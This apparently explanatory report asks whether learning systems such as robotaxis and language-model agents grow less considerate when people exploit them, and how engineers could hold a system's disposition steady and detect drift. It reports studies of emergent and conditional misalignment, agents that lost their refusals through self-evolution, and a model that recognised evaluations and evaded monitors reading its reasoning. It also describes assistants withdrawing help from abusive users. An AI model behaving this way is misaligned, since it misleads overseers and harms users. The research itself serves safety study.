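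Other models have been more cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more inclined to cooperate in the repeated game than people are. In *M-CARE* (2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played ten games and neither ever defected. Sonnet then played ten games against a smaller Claude model that had been instructed to be aggressive. Sonnet never defected first, but it answered defection with defection. Both models cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that retaliated as soon as its partner defected and cooperated again when the partner did. This is the conditional cooperation that the third view recommends, though the evidence comes from a handful of games.

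Verbal abuse seems to make assistants withdraw. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight assistants in July 2026. In 48 conversations with each, a user asked for harmless help, such as with code or a plan, and grew more abusive over five messages. No assistant ended a conversation for good in its first three replies. In the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of its 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four of the assistants never did. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available, but did visible work on the task in only seven of its final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5. The researchers did not record whether any assistant was rude in return, so some may have been. An assistant that stops helping is less useful to the abusive user, much as a car is less useful when it avoids a junction where people block it.

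The best evidence of spread within an encounter comes from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study that gave language models a personality questionnaire before and after five rounds of a three-player game. The games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and the players talked before each decision. In some games, all three players had the same neutral but competitive instructions. In others, one player was told to be kind and another to win by any means, including lying. The table shows how the scores of the player with neutral instructions changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

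| Model | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, with a malicious player | Machiavellianism, all neutral | Machiavellianism, with a malicious player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

After the games, two of the models gave harsher questionnaire answers on matters unrelated to the games, and the shift was larger if they had played with a malicious player. The other two changed little or became slightly nicer. Playing with a malicious player can therefore change how a model presents itself in general, but the effect depends on the model. The questionnaire measures only a model's description of itself, which may differ from how it would treat the next person.

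None of these studies changed the models' parameters. GPT-4 kept retaliating for ten rounds because each prompt included the history of the game, and a new game would have begun without that history. Recent work still focuses on immediate reactions. *From Apology to Action* (2026), for example, examines whether models apologise after a defection and how their opponents respond, but each scenario is separate, so a defection in one cannot affect behaviour in the next. All of this is in-context adaptation, which lasts only if someone trains on the transcripts or the agent keeps notes.

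### Lessons that agents keep

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems to test how an agent's record of past results affects its later choices. The agent lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem (0.5/1.2) or 10 on a hard one (0.5/5).

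The researchers first trained agents to use the tool when appropriate, then let them build up a history of easy problems that rarely required it. After five rounds, one agent's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems, but the agent carried the habit over to hard ones, where it did harm. Similarly, a car that learned to leave small gaps among alert commuters could wrongly leave the same gaps outside a school.

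In a second test, on cooperation, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluding brought a high reward if enough agents joined in and a loss if too few did. The more effective of two methods of training against collusion had cut the rate from 77% to 36% in the version that needed four colluders. When collusion was easy, early successes encouraged the agents and the rate climbed again. When it took six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged them. This fits the push-or-wait model, in which a car learns to push only if pushing works. Drivers might do a lot to keep a robotaxi polite by refusing to give way when it pushes in its first weeks.

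The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* is a more worrying case, because it had saved only strategies for fixing software. Even so, it refused far fewer harmful instructions, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, the researchers gave leading models a record of which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated one of those actions even though it now harmed the user or the business. When a medical agent was told that the user had been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

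Deleting the notes would presumably undo these changes. The same paper also reports tests on models that had updated their own parameters, which would make the changes last. Some had improved by inventing and solving coding problems, and their scores on safety tests declined gradually over 200 training steps. Another, which had taught itself to use a computer, lost its caution about phishing websites.

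No one had mistreated these agents. They became less restrained while practising ordinary tasks, probably because the tasks didn't reward restraint. So when a deployed system becomes less considerate, it is harder to conclude that exploitation was the cause. A car that spent a year among courteous drivers might also become somewhat less courteous if its training never rewarded courtesy.

### The missing experiment

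The most direct way to test Deroy's forecast would be to train a benevolent agent among people who exploit it, then see how it treats people who cooperate. No published study seems to have done both, though several have done something close to one of these steps.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, come closest. They trained language models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played against copies of itself and received reward only for its own points. All of them ended up greedy, even those that had been fairly cooperative at first. In a game about sharing coins, players could tell each other how much the coins were worth to them. The trained models told the truth about this and then demanded all the coins.

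The cooperative models began with partners as cooperative as they were, but they learned during training to take advantage of each other. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) had reported a similar result with small networks. Learners whose partner always cooperated learned to exploit it, and learners whose partner was always selfish became selfish too. Only those whose partner played a version of tit-for-tat learned to cooperate. An agent that trains for its own points can therefore become unkind as easily among kind people as among unkind ones. If the same is true of cars, the reward matters more than how drivers treat them, which favours the view that designers decide how aggressive the cars become.

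Piche and colleagues then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account how an agent's moves affect its partner's results as well as its own. The agents learned to cooperate but to retaliate against greed. The researchers tested them with fixed partners, including some that always cooperated, which is roughly the second half of the missing experiment. The table shows average points per round in a game where players divide items they value differently.

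| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | Trained agent | 110 | 110 |
| Trained agent | Always cooperates | 134 | 103 |
| Trained agent | Always greedy | 82 | 87 |
| Always cooperates | Always greedy | 68 | 142 |

The trained agent protected itself well against greedy partners, but it took advantage of those who never resisted. Two perfect cooperators would have earned about 128 points each in this game. By taking a little more than its share, the trained agent gained about 6 points, while its partner lost about 25. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, it cooperated with partners who never resisted. The method was also unreliable, since two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. Because the agents had trained against current and earlier copies of themselves, the results don't show how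 a history of being exploited would have changed them.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) addresses the first half of the experiment, making cooperators harder to exploit. Its cooperative agents trained against an exploiter that was also learning. On the paper's measure of how much a free-rider can gain, where lower is better, they scored between 1.2 and 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for agents trained against a fixed exploiter. The training made them tougher, but an agent can become harder to exploit without becoming less kind to a partner who plays fair.

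The mix of partners may matter most. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained with varied partners learned to work out whom they were facing and ended up cooperating with each other. Agents trained only against one other learner ended up in mutual defection. A robotaxi meets many kinds of drivers, which should help. But if engineers retrain it mainly on the merges where it got stuck, it will learn from a much less varied set of drivers, in which pushy ones are heavily overrepresented.

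A fuller version of the experiment could start with an agent that gives some weight to its partner's points. Researchers would train one copy with exploiters, a second with fair partners and a third with partners who defect whatever it does. Comparing the three would separate the effect of exploitation from that of hostility in general. Researchers would then stop the learning, erase any notes and pair each copy with cooperative people it had never met, both in the same game and in an unfamiliar one. The agent's first move would be especially informative because its new partner would not yet have done anything to provoke it.

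If the exploited copy cooperated less on that first move, it might have come to care less about people, or it might only expect less cooperation from them. The Trust game that Karpus and colleagues used with humans could distinguish between these explanations. An agent that had only learned to be wary of people would still share the points when it played second, after the person had cooperated.

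## Can a learning system's disposition be held in place?

Ideally, a car that people exploit would become warier of pushy drivers without becoming less considerate. Engineers can aim for this by restricting which parts of the system learn, limiting how far it can move from a version they trust, or changing what it learns from. None of these methods fully achieves that goal, and several preserve the car's kindness partly by leaving it easy to exploit.

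### Learning about drivers with a fixed objective

One method is to let the car update its estimates of other people but not its objective. The merge planner of Arbabi and colleagues works this way. It keeps a probability distribution, called a belief, over each driver's hidden traits. The belief favours no type of driver at the start of each encounter, and a neural network updates it as the driver moves. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the best expected reward given that belief. The reward function never changes. Completing the merge earns 5 points, each decision step of delay loses 0.3, making another driver brake hard loses 5, and entering an unsafe gap loses 10.

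With a normal driver approaching, the car merged in front and reached the main road after 11.9 seconds. With an aggressive driver, it waited, merged behind and took a second longer. For a third test, the researchers had in mind people who might become "combative" once they know that self-driving cars put safety first. The driver behaved normally for three seconds and then sped up to close the gap. The car had been accelerating to merge ahead, but it braked to a stop and let the driver pass. Because its belief about the driver starts afresh in each encounter, this experience would not change how the car treats the next one.

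Two other versions of the planner show why a car should keep learning about people. One assumed everyone drove normally. It took risks, and beyond a certain point more planning made its results worse. The other allowed for different kinds of drivers but couldn't learn which kind it was facing. It was safer but too cautious, and took longer to merge.

A fixed objective doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, though. The planner counts each later reward at 90% of the one before, so the penalties for delay can never add up to more than 3 points. Suppose the car becomes convinced that nobody will ever let it in. Waiting forever then scores −3. If we ignore the short time a merge takes, forcing one driver to brake hard scores 0, because the car gains 5 points for merging and loses 5 for the braking, while taking an unsafe gap scores −5. A pessimistic enough car would therefore force a driver to brake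 rather than wait, but it still wouldn't take an unsafe gap.

That pessimism can't build up as long as the belief resets each time. It could build up if engineers replaced the neutral starting belief with one learned from a city where people bully robotaxis. The method also requires a system that keeps its beliefs separate from its objective.

### A penalty for moving away from a trusted policy

Engineers can also train a system to earn reward while penalising it for behaving differently from a policy they trust. If π is the new policy and π₀ the trusted one, training maximises

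E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

E[r] is the average reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. (In the retraining theorem above, β had a different meaning.) The best policy under this objective is

π(action) ∝ π₀(action) · exp(r(action)/β)

Training multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this formula has long been familiar in statistical physics and control theory, and that researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

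Suppose the trusted policy pushes in 5% of contested merges, and pushing now earns 1 point more than waiting, as in the push-or-wait example once drivers exploit the car. If x is the new probability of pushing, training maximises

x − β · [x ln(x/0.05) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.95)]

Setting the slope to zero gives

x/(1 − x) = (1/19) · exp(1/β)

The trusted policy's odds of pushing are 1 to 19, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so the car pushes in 28% of contested merges. At β = 2, the factor is about 1.65, so the car pushes in 8%. Without the penalty, it would push every time. An action that the trusted policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

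Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a penalty of this kind on simulated driving. They used self-play, in which the same policy controls every road user, and the reward ignored manners. A road user earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. In a second set of runs, the researchers added a penalty for distance from a frozen policy that imitated just 30 minutes of human driving. (They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula above doesn't describe their result exactly.)

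They then put each policy in control of one car among recorded human traffic. The penalty cut the share of scenarios in which the car caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Cars trained with it also kept larger gaps, yielded at intersections and avoided cutting in, but they were slower, averaging 64 time steps per scenario instead of 38. So a car can learn some considerate driving from a trusted policy even if its reward doesn't include courtesy. But the researchers judged courtesy by watching videos and didn't count how often the cars yielded. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the car, let alone learn to exploit it.

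The penalty protects against drift only if π₀ stays the same. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to retrain a language model repeatedly. Engineers can measure each new version's distance from the original model, which keeps later versions near it, or from the previous version, which limits each step but lets the steps add up. They have good reason to choose the second, because it lets the model improve more at its training task.

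The table continues the driving example at β = 2 and assumes that pushing keeps its advantage of 1 point.

| Release | Pushes if the original stays the reference | Pushes if each release becomes the next reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% |
| 4 | 8% | 28% |
| 6 | 8% | 51% |
| 10 | 8% | 89% |

After n releases, a moving reference leads to the same policy as a single release with the penalty divided by n. A stricter penalty therefore only delays the change. At β = 10, the car pushes in at 5.5% of contested merges after the first release, up from 5%, a change testers could easily miss. After 40 releases, it pushes in at 74%. At one release every five hours, the pace Cursor reports for its coding assistant, 40 releases would take just over a week.

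Keeping the original reference avoids this but can block changes that nobody would object to. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a distance penalty kept a language model from learning some harmless new tasks, while mixing ordinary examples into the training data did not. A car tied to a policy from one city might similarly struggle to learn the customs of another.

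### Limits that training can't change

Engineers can put some rules outside the learned part of the system, where training can't change them. The best-known set for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its five rules say that a car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as given by others, not taken, must be careful where it can't see well, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

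According to GearBrain's *Watch Mobileye's autonomous car push through traffic as assertively as a human*, a learned planner in Mobileye's car proposes manoeuvres and a separate RSS layer checks them. Waymo's onboard checks work similarly.

RSS turns the rules into formulas. A car following another in the same direction has to keep a distance of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

In this formula, v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 38 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify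 that cars obeying the same-lane rules do not collide.

The proof depends on its assumptions. For example, if the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it. Engineers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the required distance would then grow to 52 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such defensive driving prevents a normal flow of traffic.

RSS was designed to limit danger but not rudeness. The researchers considered requiring a merging car not to affect anyone else, but rejected this because such a car would block traffic. Under RSS, a car without priority may enter a junction as long as the driver who has priority can stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. But RSS's standard is looser than this report's definition, which counts taking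 someone's right of way as aggressive even if they can stop. In a queue moving at 2 metres per second, the safe distance in the example falls to about 5 metres. A car could repeatedly cut into that queue without breaking the distance rule, so a learned planner could become much less considerate while staying within the limits.

Engineers could tighten the formula to protect other drivers' comfort as well as their safety. If b were a gentle 2 metres per second squared, the car could merge only where the driver behind would never have to brake harder than that. The required gap at 54 km/h would then be about 74 metres. Gaps that long are rare at rush hour, so the car would be stuck again.

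The rules also don't make it less rewarding to exploit the car. Mobileye's *responsibility-sensitive safety* requires a car to give up its right of way if another driver is about to violate it. This is clearly the right rule for avoiding crashes, but it means a driver who ignores the car's right of way will usually get through first.

### Choosing what the system learns from

Another approach is to leave hostile encounters out of the training data, so that the car can't learn to barge back when drivers barge in. But this could make the car more aggressive, because it also can't learn to predict such drivers and may push in too often, like a car trained among passive simulated drivers.

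It makes more sense to train each part of the system on a different selection of the recordings. Engineers could train the prediction software on every encounter, including hostile ones, and train the driving policy on a mix in which hostile encounters are no more common than on the road. This would correct the bias that arises when a company retrains mainly on the merges where its cars got stuck. But like a fixed objective, it requires separate parts for prediction and driving.

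Adding harmless examples suppressed emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that harmless examples can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

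The same thing happened with a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code. Harmless training worked better when it came after the insecure code. In models first trained only on insecure code, 10,000 harmless examples reduced the rate to 0.41% when the instructions asked for code-like answers.

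A car retrained on mostly courteous traffic might likewise drive politely except in conditions like those in which people bullied it. Some of this would be welcome, since a car should respond differently to a driver who is cutting in. But the network could learn the wrong condition. If most of the bullying happened at dusk in the rain, the car might become pushy on any wet evening, even around courteous drivers.

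Training against varied partners should make this less likely, because it exposes the network to rude and considerate drivers in all kinds of conditions. Cornelisse and colleagues found a related safety benefit. Cars trained only among recorded drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenarios with such drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenarios with copies of themselves. Cars trained with the distance penalty in self-play, where partners range from near-random beginners to skilled drivers, did well in both settings. But variety doesn't guarantee kindness. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to cooperate still took advantage of partners who never resisted, so designers also need a reward that discourages exploiting such partners.

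### Stopping a narrow lesson from spreading

Designers sometimes want a system to learn tough behavior in one setting without becoming tough in general. Inoculation prompting is a method of training language models with this aim. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave the training examples an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

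In a simple case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to turn it into a general habit.

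The method also worked when a model was trained on insecure code. When the training instructions described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, it still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. The instruction has to describe the trait, since one that closely resembled a successful instruction but left out the bad behaviour did not help.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), found that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model on each one. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out harmful traits at all, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them.

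Inoculation doesn't necessarily remove the trait, and certain instructions can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that made GPT-4.1 say its name was Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in a particular format. They then trained new copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these copies rarely or never gave the name without the instruction, but with it they did so nearly every time. Some gave it even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), instructions brought suppressed behaviour back more strongly if they put the network in an internal state close to its state during training.

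Researchers have had some success reducing this problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, only the exact training instruction produced misaligned answers. The rate was about 12%, compared with 22% when the training answers came from another model. A variant of the method, described in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), let less of the unwanted trait through in all 36 comparisons, although three of the differences could be chance. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but every related cue the researchers tried still increased misalignment.

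These results also qualify the earlier suggestion that an acceptable reason stops a model from generalizing bad behavior it was trained on. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, it behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled those requests. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. A car that learned to be firm with obvious queue-jumpers might be harsher than intended in situations that only look like queue-jumping.

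A driving planner usually has no written instructions, but engineers could try something similar with an extra input signal. They would turn the signal on for training examples in which a driver exploits the car and leave it off on the road. The network could then associate pushing with the signal instead of with merging in general. If the language model results carry over, anything that resembles the signal might still trigger pushing.

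Developers can also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It explains why Claude should act in certain ways and sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. If language models do learn to play a character, reasons may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than a list of approved answers would. A written text also gives developers a reference that doesn't change when they retrain the model. But the text affects the model only through training, so the model's behaviour could still drift from it if users' ratings keep rewarding something else.

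### Which changes should designers want?

Holding a system's disposition in place leaves it exploitable, because it can't learn from bad treatment. In the example with β = 2, the car pushes in only 8% of contested merges, even though pushing is worth 1 point more than waiting, so it gives up 92% of what it could gain by always pushing. Drivers who notice that it nearly always waits have good reason to keep cutting in. If the car is a taxi stuck in a side street, its makers will come under pressure to weaken or drop the penalty.

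So designers need to decide which changes they want. A car should learn that drivers at a particular ramp rarely take turns, and be able to claim its own turn more often as a result. But it should not learn to take other people's turns, or to treat their time as less important because someone else took its turn. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot should learn to recognise people who claim the same refund twice, without becoming curt with everyone who asks for a refund.

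A single distance penalty can't separate these changes, because it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. Engineers could use a weak penalty for the car's own turn and a strong one for other people's. The car in the example would then push 74% of the time on its own turn, with β = 0.25, and 8% of the time on someone else's, with β = 2. A fixed rule could forbid pushing on someone else's turn altogether. The car would still have to identify whose turn it was, which is often unclear at a merge.

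Designers may also want to change how much weight the car gives to others, since freezing its disposition would preserve any mistake in their first choice, such as making the car too deferential. It seems reasonable to let engineers change the objective or the trusted policy, but only deliberately and after comparing the new version with both the original and the previous release. Pedestrians and cyclists should have some say in that decision, because they share the road with the car but can't choose its settings.

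## Would drift be noticed after deployment?

Safeguards in training can fail unnoticed, so somebody also has to check how the cars treat people after deployment. A company with thousands of cars could detect a small loss of courtesy within days if it counted the right things. Outsiders would need far longer, and the rules now being developed are almost entirely about safety.

### What to measure

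The most direct measure is how often the car fails to yield when it should. Engineers have to define an encounter, for example as any moment when the car and another road user are due to reach the same piece of road within three seconds of each other. They also need a rule for who should go first. Traffic law provides one at most crossings, but at a merge where drivers customarily take turns, someone has to write that custom down as a rule.

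People monitoring the cars should count unnecessary yields separately from failures to yield, because a single total of yields would mix assertive driving with aggressive driving. Suppose a car used to give up its own turn in 300 of 1,000 encounters and now does so in 100. It has become more assertive. If it also now fails to yield when it should in four of 1,000 encounters, up from two, it has become more aggressive too.

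Measuring the gaps the car takes and the delay it imposes on others can reveal rudeness that breaks no rule. The smallest 5% of gaps are more informative than the average, because a car could leave plenty of room on most merges and very little on a few. Delay is probably best measured against the baseline suggested earlier for a courtesy term, in which both sides follow the rules of the road.

Engineers should then break all these numbers down by type of road user and by what that person did first. A car's disposition has not changed if the car is firmer only with drivers who barge in, but it probably has changed if the car leaves less room for a cyclist who did nothing to prompt this.

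Figures from the road also change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as a new city, a wet winter or drivers getting used to robotaxis. Testing every release on the same recorded encounters removes these differences. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo already runs each candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. Engineers could score similar runs on courtesy, though they would need scenarios where the car could drive rudely.

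A serious weakness of replays is that the recorded people can't react to the car. Waymo compares a replay to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves the same way whatever the car does. Simulated people can react but, as already noted, may be too passive, which would make a pushy car look harmless. A sensible approach would be to use both methods and investigate when their results differ.

### Fewer crashes, worse manners

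A car's crash rate can fall while it becomes less courteous, because a crash happens only when there is a conflict and nobody manages to avoid the collision. Suppose a car fails to yield in 2.0 of every 1,000 encounters and one in 10,000 of those failures ends in a crash, which is 0.2 crashes per million encounters. The next version fails to yield 2.5 times per 1,000 encounters, but it brakes better, so only one failure in 20,000 ends in a crash. The crash rate falls by more than a third, to 0.125 per million, although the car fails to yield 25% more often.

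Other people can also keep the crash rate down, which improves the company's safety figures. A driver who expects a robotaxi to push ahead will brake earlier, and a pedestrian will wait on the kerb.

### How many encounters it takes

Suppose engineers want to know whether failures to yield have risen from 2.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 encounters. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and they want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of encounters they need from each release is about

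n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0020 and p₂ is 0.0025. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 141,000 encounters per release.

If each car has ten such encounters a day, a fleet of 4,000 cars collects that many in three and a half days. If the company first tries the new version on 5% of those cars, collecting them takes ten weeks. A company with 50 cars would need more than nine months, by which time it would probably have released several more versions.

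Replaying the same encounters with both versions requires fewer encounters, because only those in which the versions behave differently affect the comparison. Suppose that, per 1,000 encounters, the new version fails to yield in 0.7 where the old one yielded, and yields in 0.2 where the old one failed to. The net rise in failures is again 0.5 per 1,000, but about 28,000 encounters are enough to detect it.

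In practice, both figures are too low. Encounters at the same junction resemble each other, so each one adds less information than the formula assumes. Engineers will also track many metrics at once. If they test 40 at the 5% level, they will get about two false alarms per release even if nothing has changed. A standard correction for this raises the requirement from 141,000 encounters to nearly 300,000.

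The labels are another source of error. No one can watch 141,000 encounters, so software has to decide which were failures. If it wrongly flags one courteous encounter in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 3.0 per 1,000 when the true rate is 2.0. A constant error would matter little, but an update to the labelling software could change the error, which could look like drift or hide it. Engineers therefore need to run the current labelling software on the old recordings as well as the new ones.

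### Ten small steps

A gradual change is much harder to see. If each release adds 0.1 failures per 1,000 encounters, detecting a single step from 2.0 to 2.1 with the same confidence would take about 3.2 million encounters per release. The table shows the chance of finding a statistically significant rise with 141,000 encounters per release, depending on which earlier release engineers use for comparison.

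| Release | Failures per 1,000 encounters | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 8% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7% | over 99% |

By the tenth release, the car fails to yield 50% more often than the original did. If an engineer compares each release only with the previous one, each comparison has about a 1 in 12 chance of raising an alarm. A single alarm would be easy to dismiss, because 1 in 40 comparisons would raise one even if nothing had changed. Comparing the tenth release with the original makes the change obvious.

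Figures from when the original version was on the road are a poor baseline because the roads have changed since then. The company can get a better one by keeping the original software and running it in simulation on this year's encounters alongside the new release. If the company deliberately makes its cars more assertive, it can keep the first baseline, add a second, and record the reason for the change.

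A fixed limit, such as a maximum of 3.0 failures per 1,000, is not a substitute, because all ten releases in the table would pass it.

Frequent releases make drift harder to notice. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a company would need about 28,000 encounters an hour to make even the simplest comparison between one version and the next.

### Looking inside the model

Engineers can also look for drift in a language model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in that activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To find a vector for callousness, engineers would have the model answer the same questions callously and kindly, record the network's activity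 each time, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity in callous answers − average activity in kind answers

They can then measure how far the model's activity points along v when it answers ordinary users. If the average rises from release to release, the model may be getting more callous, even if no single answer looks bad.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two small open models and three traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They fine-tuned the models on various data sets and measured how far each model's activity moved along each vector. The movement correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the vectors can detect side effects of training.

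But engineers have to name a trait before they can look for it, and a model could drift in a way nobody thought to describe. Data meant to bring out one bad trait often strengthened others too, so a rising score may not show exactly what has gone wrong. The method also works best when the versions are closely related. If a company trains a new network from scratch for each release, the direction that represented callousness in the old network may not represent it in the new one.

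Nobody seems to have published a persona vector for a driving planner. Engineers could try to build one by comparing the network's activity in considerate and inconsiderate merges. It is unknown whether the same direction in that activity would also distinguish considerate from inconsiderate driving at crossings and in car parks. Testing this would provide evidence on whether a planner has anything like a character.

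Internal checks become more valuable when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave well only while being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Replaying a set of conversations is therefore a weaker check on such a model than on an older one, so companies also need to sample real conversations.

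A planner trained only on traffic presumably has no concept of a test, but it could still drive differently in simulation because simulated traffic differs from real traffic in ways the network has learned to respond to. Comparing how courteously it drives in simulation and on the road would show whether this is happening.

### What Waymo checks before a release

Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that it has published more about its release decisions than any other robotaxi company. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses. Nine cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification, collision avoidance, predicted collisions, high-severity situations, the worst plausible result of known bugs, risk management and monitoring in the field. The other three relate most directly to how the car treats people.

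| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowings, including the delay they cause other vehicles | Delay the car causes by going first |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules, partly as success rates per encounter | Rudeness that is legal |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Small discourtesies that nobody flags as notable |

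None of the twelve criteria is specifically about courtesy, but the rules-of-the-road criterion comes closest to the measure in the worked example. If yielding is one of the behaviours Waymo prioritises, its staff may already be counting failures to yield per encounter. But another criterion counts the time other drivers lose when the car is in their way, so it will tend to favour more assertive versions.

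It is also unclear whether Waymo has a fixed baseline. Reviewers compare a release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases. They also see a "hillclimbing report", a set of measures that shows whether each release improves on others, but only for information. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation and doesn't publish them. Drift will eventually cause a release to miss the targets for yielding if they stay the same, but not if staff relax them a little each time.

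The specialist responsible for each criterion writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release a new version. The board can also limit a release to certain places or a certain mileage, and the company rolls out new versions in phases. According to Favarò and colleagues, a single event has blocked a whole deployment. A serious near miss could do that, but a slightly shorter gap at merges would be very unlikely to do so unless someone has set a target for that gap.

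### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses a risk much like the one in Deroy's forecast. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A robotaxi whose pushy driving makes human drivers pushier, and which then learns from those drivers, would be a fair example.

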